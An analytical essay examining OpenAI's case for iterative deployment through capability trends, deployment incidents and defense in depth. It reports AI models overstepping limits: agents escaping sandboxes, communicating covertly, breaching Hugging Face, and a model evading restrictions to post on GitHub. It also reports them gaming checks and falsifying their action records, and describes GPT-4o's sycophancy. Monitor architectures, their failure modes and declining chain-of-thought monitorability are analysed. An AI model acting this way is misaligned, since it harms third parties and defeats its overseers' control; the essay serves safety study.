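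In 2023, OpenAI hoped for a gradual takeoff but did not treat it as settled. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the takeoff from the first AGI to its successors "could be slow or fast", and that many at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. One reason was that an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of computing hardware that developers could suddenly put to work on a newly capable system.

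The same statement goes further in discussing AI that can speed up its own development. Even if the transition starts slowly, OpenAI wrote, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". It thought that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that AGI developers might need to coordinate on slowing down at critical points. The March 2025 post has no equivalent passage, which leaves a gap in its argument, because lessons from earlier systems would matter most in the final stages, when developers would have the least time to learn them on OpenAI's 2023 forecast.

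Christiano answered the worry about self-improvement by arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. This may well be true, and it would give developers a warning. But continuous progress can still be too fast to learn from. Iterative deployment depends on how much capability grows in the time developers take to release a system, study it and fix what went wrong.

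### The measured trends

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, publishes some of the most useful measurements of the pace of progress. It estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

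The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but not at a constant rate. METR's January figures imply that it has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, gives a doubling time of a little over four months for METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

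Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's pages on the index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the top score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the faster pace seems to have held without another large change.

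Both series support OpenAI's view that capabilities grow smoothly. Neither shows anything like a jump from toy problems to world-changing ones, and extrapolating from the 2024 and 2025 results would have predicted 2026 fairly well. But both accelerated markedly around 2024, which a developer relying on the earlier trend would have missed.

A broad average can hide sudden change in particular abilities. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score when the set launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version fourteen months later. Epoch's overall index rose at its usual pace throughout. When a safeguard depends on models being unable to do a particular thing, the progress that matters is in that ability,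 and it may look much more like progress on FrontierMath than like the index.

The doubling times also give a rough idea of how much a developer can learn between models. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 took nine months. Over nine months, time horizons would grow about 2.6 times at the pace METR measured since 2019, nearly five times if they doubled every four months, and about eight times if they doubled every 89 days. A developer that spent nine months studying a model today would be applying the lessons to a system several times more capable, at least by this measure, even if progress were continuous.

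In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If the strongest models' horizons stopped growing smoothly, METR's graph would probably not show it until METR had built harder tasks.

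## Learning from deployment

Premise 2 of OpenAI's argument is that deploying weaker systems reveals failures that earlier testing misses. In 2023 OpenAI described its method as "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The loop has to be tight because, at the recent pace of progress, a developer that takes several months to learn a lesson may by then be training a much stronger model.

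### The loop step by step

In April 2023 OpenAI justified iterative deployment by writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and said that observing real misuse let it build safeguards against that misuse rather than theoretical risks. As an example of learning from ordinary use, it said that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that a main source of data for the improvement was answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong. GPT-4 was also a stronger model in other ways, so the figure does not show how much user feedback contributed.

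One turn of the loop has seven steps:

1. Tests before release. The developer measures what the model can do, checks how it answers risky requests, and has testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Limited access. A small group of customers, employees or randomly chosen users gets the model.
3. Monitoring. Staff and software watch what people do with the model and what the model does, and users complain.
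4. Detection. Somebody recognises one of these signals as a failure and tells a person who has the authority to act.
5. A fix or a rollback. The developer changes the model or its safeguards, or brings back the previous version.
6. New tests. The developer turns the failure into a test for later models.
7. Wider access. More people get the model, and the developer applies what it learned to the next one.

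A company can miss a lesson at any of these steps. It may log a failure that nobody recognises, recognise it but decide it isn't serious, or fix it without writing a test that would catch it next time.

A limited release can also miss rare failures. Suppose a company gives a model to 10,000 people, checks one conversation with each, and finds no failures. It can then be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. A failure that affected 3 in 10,000 of them would reach 150,000 people a week. Wide release can therefore reveal failures too rare for a pilot to find, but only by exposing many people to them.

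### Misuse of GPT-3

In March 2022 OpenAI reviewed its experience of running GPT-3 and other models through its API. It had been studying malicious uses of AI since 2018 and worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It had therefore designed its rules and detection systems mainly to stop people from generating misleading political content with GPT-3, or malware with Codex, its model for writing code.

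OpenAI stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, for purposes that included promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected.

OpenAI based one of its safeguards on a theory that turned out to be wrong. People running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped how much text its customers could generate at once. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the caps had little effect on how often customers broke its rules. It came to think that short posts that made misleading content look popular might be the greater risk. OpenAI probably could not have learned this without customers.

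The tests available before release had missed the problem partly because academics had designed them for other purposes. Some used multiple-choice questions, although GPT-3's customers were asking it to write. Others measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, or left out categories that OpenAI had found to go along with misuse, such as erotic content. OpenAI wrote new measures of toxic output and trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to spot content that broke its rules. It also used both to clean the training data for later models, applying what it had learned from GPT-3's users.

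Much of the harm presumably fell on the people who received the spam and anyone who bought the medical products. OpenAI did not estimate how great it was. The company admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy. It also admitted that it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had first regarded the model as an internal research project.

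OpenAI's conclusion that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most" may partly reflect which misuse it could detect. Spam for a miracle cure is easy to recognise, whereas anyone running a competent influence operation tries to make each request look ordinary. In the same review, OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. Even so, GPT-3 is the best of the four cases for premise 2 (release reveals failures that testing misses), because OpenAI's staff had thought hard about misuse beforehand and customers still surprised them.

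### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by the next day every user had it. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) cited widespread reports that it had supported delusions.

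The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

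OpenAI had put the update through its usual review. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

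The A/B test was itself a small deployment, and its results were misleading because users were reacting to single responses, and flattering responses are pleasant to receive. In its first account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users' approval had helped cause the fault in training and then helped hide it in testing. Developers who rely on users' approval will tend to have the most trouble finding faults that users enjoy.

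OpenAI found the problem through wide release, when people reported strange answers and compared them in public. It watched the early signals for two days, and by Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days.

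Outsiders could see the model's flattery but could not examine its training. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and thought that changes in them might explain the flattery. OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had co-written the 2022 review of GPT-3, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

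Users bore the harm, and OpenAI did not estimate it. The company said it had learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Bringing back the old model could not undo anything users had done that weekend with the new one's encouragement.

OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its review, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely, give testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had not expected this update to matter much and had said little about it.

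The case supports premise 2, but less strongly than GPT-3 does. OpenAI's tests missed the failure and its users found it. But the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI could therefore have tested for the fault in the laboratory. It could learn only from real use how much some people had come to rely on the answers.

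### A long-running model inside OpenAI

The failures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were different because nobody was asking the models to misbehave and the public was not using them. One set came from the long-running model that OpenAI paused and then restored to some employees. OpenAI traced these failures to the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

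In one case the model discovered a better method of training small language models while working on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to publish on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that kept it off the outside internet, and then published. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries built on it, including one by a model from Anthropic.

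In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. An automated check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the next one. Most of OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each action here could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the check.

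Before restoring access, OpenAI found that the model became worse at retaining its instructions as a task went on, and trained it to retain them for longer. OpenAI's new monitor reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

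That judgement seems to have depended partly on luck. One of the low-severity actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, and it did no harm only because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other OpenAI employees' machines. The replay was also a fairly easy test for the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them with these failures in mind.

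The damage was small and fell mostly on OpenAI, and the new training method that leaked was harmless. It would have been much worse if the model had published something dangerous or private, because closing the posting would not have made people forget what they had read.

This case supports premise 2 for internal deployment but not for public release. At least one of the failures, the GitHub posting, happened during an internal evaluation rather than ordinary use. The case also supports the concern that a sandbox can seem secure until a stronger model tests it, since the earlier models had given up.

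### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that its own AI agents, models that use software tools on their own, had broken into Hugging Face.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards because it wanted to know its models' full ability before deciding what safeguards a release would need. It put the agents in separate sandboxes and did not intend them to communicate or reach the internet.

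Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages through a service inside OpenAI's network and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that roughly 5 per cent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

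The attack did not even help the agents cheat on the test. Within about four hours of the first message, they had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

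The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | A team noticed both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the internal service | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
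| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Found new routes and began exchanging messages again | Did not detect the activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not detect the activity |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a breach, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
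| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and disclosed its role |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to a breach of its systems, and that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the breach.

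OpenAI had several warning signs, so a lack of signals does not explain the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. On 27 June the staff on call connected the suspicious activity with the agents' messages. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know that the messages existed or why they mattered. In terms of the loop, OpenAI had monitoring, but its detection was incomplete because what some employees knew did not reach the people who could have stopped the test.

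The repair in early July also failed. OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used, but a day after testing resumed, other agents had found new ones. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Closing one way out of the sandbox doesn't stop a model from looking for another, and the next case can easily start from a flaw nobody has found yet.

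The delay may have made the model worse. OpenAI reviewed the training records and reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had then reinforced the probing, so a fault that staff saw in May was probably stronger by July.

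Outsiders suffered much of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that Hugging Face confirmed access to five customer datasets. The agents also used an account at another company and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. None of those affected had agreed to take part in a test. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general, whose lawsuit OpenAI disputes, calls the attack foreseeable. After the events of May and June, it is hard to deny that further escapes were foreseeable, though few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack another company together.

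In August and September, OpenAI paused some of its training and made its safety rules stricter. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves software tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which was a sensible response to one cause of the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before July, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In June, the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

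There is some evidence that the new monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its expanded safeguards, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging but unsurprising, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it knew of the incident. Better evidence came in September, when another model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. But this was still the kind of failure that OpenAI had just spent weeks preparing for.

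The case gives premise 2 little support, because the agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI released the model that drove them. OpenAI's argument treats testing as safe and release as the point when a system first affects the world, but here the harm occurred at step one of the loop. Rules that take effect on release may have the same gap. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's AI rules might not cover the model, since OpenAI had not put it on the market.

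The case favours deployment in one respect, because experience with customers seems to have produced safeguards that would have helped a great deal. OpenAI had developed monitors and instructions for its customer products but was not using them in this test. When it later measured how readily a model would compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, the standard ChatGPT software and instructions reduced the tendency by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

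The same result suggests a limit to what developers can learn from customers. If the software around a model makes a behavior a hundred times rarer, users will rarely see it, and the developer may conclude that the model doesn't have the tendency. Deployment shows how a model behaves with its safeguards, so a developer has to remove them to find out what it would do without them, preferably somewhere it can't do any harm.

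### Which failures the loop catches

The loop works best on failures that happen often, that people can recognise, and that the developer can reverse. The failure of the GPT-4o update met all three conditions. Millions of people used the model, many could tell that its answers were absurd, and OpenAI could restore the old version. Most misuse of GPT-3 was similar, since OpenAI could see the spam and close an offending account without affecting anyone else.

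Rare failures are harder to find by testing, especially when they require several ordinary conditions to coincide. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents, which it called a rare and unexpected combination. A developer that tests for these conditions one at a time may find nothing alarming. The GPT-4o changes had also passed their separate tests. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of conditions (ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three). Deployment has the advantage that wide use will eventually produce many of the combinations a developer did not think to test, but this does not help if the first occurrence is a disaster.

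A failure can appear too late for the developer to learn from it and correct the model. An A/B test that lasts a few days cannot measure how months of relying on a flattering model for advice affect a person. By the time the effect is clear, the developer may have replaced the model, and it will be hard to separate the model's influence from everything else in the person's life. The effect on jobs was similarly hard to measure. In 2022 OpenAI thought its models might already be significantly affecting the labour market, and knew of local cases, but said that it lacked a good understanding of the net effect.

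Concealed failures are the most worrying, because developers can only learn from failures that somebody notices. In both of the 2026 cases, investigators could follow what the models were doing partly because the models wrote down their reasons. That source of evidence may not last. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers examined showed, in places, a different command from the one the agent had run. The alterations they saw were small and mostly meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but people read the same records. The 7 per cent figure also leaves out any transcript altered well enough to escape detection.

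Developers can therefore misread a period without incidents. It may mean that the safeguards are working, or that the models have become better at getting around them unnoticed. Developers cannot tell which from deployment experience, and the second explanation becomes more plausible as models become more capable.

Irreversible failures cause trouble when the developer tries to fix them. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o within a day, but it could not withdraw the method its model had published on GitHub, or guarantee that nobody had copied the Hugging Face data its agents had placed in a public dataset. It can still learn from such a failure, perhaps a lot, but what it learns can only help protect people later. Premise 2 is therefore reassuring only if premise 5 (mistakes are small enough to correct) also holds.

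### What an incident can teach

A developer that has noticed a failure still has to work out why it happened. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent inquiry should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. If the best models' time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by about 70 per cent during a three-month inquiry.

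The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was much smaller. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they described the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could study, and almost everything they saw dated from 7 July or later, so they could not investigate what had happened during training in May. They also did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies, which was outside their scope. They accepted no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and they praised the company's openness. They acknowledged that they had been aware while drafting the report that a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again.

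The agents' motives are probably well established, since several people examined them independently. The causes are less certain, because most of what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company wrongly saw its problem as mostly prosaic. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI's own list of causes includes models that cheat and adopt one another's goals, as well as weak sandboxes. But he is right that the technical report includes almost nothing about what OpenAI's employees were thinking when they decided to continue, which is what other companies could learn most from.

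Other developers also cannot learn from incidents they don't hear about. According to SGGP, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing, and had made 27 public. If that is accurate, OpenAI has published at most about a third of the cases, and it chose which ones. A company has good reasons to withhold some details, since a full description of an escape may help someone repeat it. But Altman argues for iterative deployment partly because it lets the world learn, and the world can learn only from the cases OpenAI publishes.

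OpenAI has begun to look for failures before they cause incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, internal use and public release as separate stages, with safeguards at each. Both documents start the learning loop earlier, before anyone outside the company has used the model.

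In November OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised in September. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. The team plans to examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, try to provoke it, and check whether it has occurred in internal use. Apollo's staff have to start with a theory of how a model might deceive its developers, because iterative deployment provides no examples of unnoticed deception.

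## Defense in depth

OpenAI's argument depends on mistakes on the way to AGI staying small enough to correct (premise 5). Defense in depth supports this premise more than any other part of its approach. It means stacking safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. When one safeguard fails and another holds, the company can fix the fault before anybody gets hurt.

In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that probably no single intervention would make AI safe, and that it was borrowing the layered approach of aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. An airliner can usually keep flying after losing one hydraulic system because it has others. A nuclear plant has backup cooling, and a containment building in case the cooling fails. A self-driving car may combine cameras with radar, so that the radar still works when glare blinds the cameras.

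### OpenAI's layers

The March 2025 post names safeguards at three stages.

| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model core safety values; teaching it to follow instructions and handle conflicting ones; making it reliable when it is uncertain; making it resist inputs designed to mislead it |
| Testing | Tests of each component and of the whole system; outside red teaming; assessments of severe risks; criteria for release |
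| Operation | Monitoring after release; open-source intelligence (searching public sources for signs of trouble); information security |

Not every entry in the table is a separate barrier. The four kinds of training all shape the same model by related methods. Testing prevents harm only if the company acts on the results, and OpenAI did not act on its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI has revised its list of layers several times. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, according to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, it described five: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. The first four are qualities of the model itself, so only the fifth would remain if training went badly wrong.

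The November 2026 version has four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. OpenAI explained that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring while it is training a model and is less sure of its alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access to the world. This is sensible, but it means that OpenAI relies mainly on fewer than four layers at any one time.

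### Independent layers and a shared fault

Several weak safeguards can work well together if they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. If four such safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases, all four will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, of those cases.

If the safeguards failed independently, the developer would also get plenty of warning. At least one of the four would fail in about 34 per cent of dangerous cases, so there would be roughly 3,400 near misses for every case that got through. A company that paid attention to these near misses would learn about its weak safeguards long before a serious accident, as premise 5 requires.

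If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single fault that defeats all four safeguards at once, 1.01 per cent of dangerous cases get through, about a hundred times as many as before. The formula for this share is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ, where *c* is the chance of the shared fault, *m* is the rate at which each safeguard otherwise misses, and *n* is the number of safeguards. The number of near misses for each accident falls from about 3,400 to about 34.

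Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Once one is possible, improving the safeguards in the ordinary way achieves very little.

| Safeguards | Each misses | Chance of a shared fault | Cases that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | none | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

Only the last row, where the shared fault becomes rarer, shows much improvement. A developer who tests one safeguard at a time could easily overlook the problem, because the shared fault raises each one's miss rate only from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent. End-to-end tests, which OpenAI also runs, would show it much more clearly. A thousand cases should produce about ten complete failures, compared with none expected if the safeguards failed independently.

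That holds only if the shared fault appears in about one case in every hundred. The 1 per cent might instead be the chance that a particular model is deceptive in a way that defeats every safeguard. In that case, 99 models out of 100 would pass the end-to-end test honestly, and the hundredth might also pass by recognising that it was being tested.

In March 2011 an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all of its emergency generators. Having many generators helped little because most stood low enough for the same wave to reach.

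The internal service that linked the Hugging Face agents' sandboxes was a similar common cause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since removed such shared services and tried to ensure that no single breach gives access to the internet. Users' liking for flattery was also a common cause in the GPT-4o update, affecting both the training and the A/B test.

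The multiplication also assumes that each safeguard examines every case. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer monitoring system that mostly works in sequence instead. Simple classifiers look at a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer reads what they flag, and an AI investigator examines what the reviewer flags. A case that the classifiers don't flag usually goes no further. If three stages in such a sequence each missed 10 per cent of dangerous cases, the system would miss about 27 per cent, because a miss at any stage lets the case through.

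The sequence saves computing power and spares staff many false alarms, but it amounts to one layer of defense. OpenAI partly compensates by setting the classifiers to flag too much, sending a random 5 per cent of what they clear to the next stage, and skipping them for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its employees' coding sessions.

### Can a model that escapes one layer escape them all?

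Mowshowitz objects to defense in depth because "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". He argues that if safety training fails and leaves a capable model with bad aims, safety testing will be less reliable, and the model will be better at evading runtime safeguards, monitoring, and any later investigation and enforcement. The skills that defeat one layer mostly defeat the others. He would still use every layer, but he would count the four after safety training as one extra chance at most.

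If each of the five layers failed 10 per cent of the time, and the failures were independent, 1 case in 100,000 would get past all of them. On Mowshowitz's estimate, it would be 1 in 100.

Layers can also weaken together without sharing a particular fault, if they all depend on the model being less capable than the people and programs guarding it. If a stronger model gets past each of the four independent safeguards half the time instead of a tenth of the time, it gets past all four in 1 case in 16, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the weaker model. Each safeguard is only five times worse, but the risk is 625 times greater because the gains multiply, just as small gains at each step eventually defeat a ten-step sandbox.

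The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for Mowshowitz's view. The agents that escaped containment had also studied how to alter the records of their own actions, so one group of agents was working against two layers. But breaking out of a sandbox takes knowledge of computer security, while fooling a monitor takes an understanding of what it looks for. A model may be much better at one than the other, so correlations of 1 seem unlikely, though by the same arithmetic, correlations far below 1 would still seriously weaken the combined defense.

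Few researchers have directly studied whether safety techniques fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to be aligned from early in its training, AI systems that collude, and a model that generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

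Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies build models now: training a model on human judgements of its answers, training it on an AI's judgements, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that these share almost all their failure modes. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, including a model that pretends to be aligned. The way they fail differs slightly, since human judges fail when they can no longer evaluate the answers, whereas an AI judge may fail if one generation of models is suddenly much stronger than the last.

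The most promising affordable combination was debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but is vulnerable to collusion between the debaters. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that learned early to deceive might evade it. In this analysis, the two share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation from safety training. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general model, so the combination is still a research proposal.

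Dung and Mai based these judgements on other people's research, not on experiments that made techniques fail, and they call the analysis exploratory. They don't estimate how often each condition would occur, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception can still fail on different occasions. The study leaves out monitoring and testing, so it applies only to the training row of OpenAI's table. Its criticism of that row is fairly persuasive, because OpenAI's training layers use the same raw material and much the same method.

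They advise preferring techniques that fail in different conditions, even if each is less reliable. The earlier numbers support this. If a fifth safeguard misses only 1 per cent of ordinary cases but shares the common fault, about 1 per cent of dangerous cases still get through. If it instead misses 30 per cent of all cases, including the same share of those where the other four fail together, the figure drops to 0.3 per cent.

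### The decline in monitorability

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, seemed to be this different kind of layer. It can reveal a plan that no single action would show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommended more work on it while warning that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

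In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results from a test of 13 models. The models had to solve problems while following an instruction about their own reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters, and none complied more than 15.4 per cent of the time. A model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't disguise a plan in it either. OpenAI said it did not know why the models had so little control or whether that would change.

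Models' ability to control their reasoning stayed low for about six months. On 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed a decrease in monitorability, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, among the most important facts about the launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In March, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning made one model much worse at controlling its reasoning, but Astra got better at this during reinforcement learning.

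Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, working this way, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. In ordinary conditions, Astra was harder than Sol to monitor from its reasoning, mainly because it wrote less, and also harder to monitor from reasoning and actions together. It was easier to monitor from its actions alone, but in one test, where both models smuggled out confidential figures when told to, this was partly because Astra hid them clumsily.

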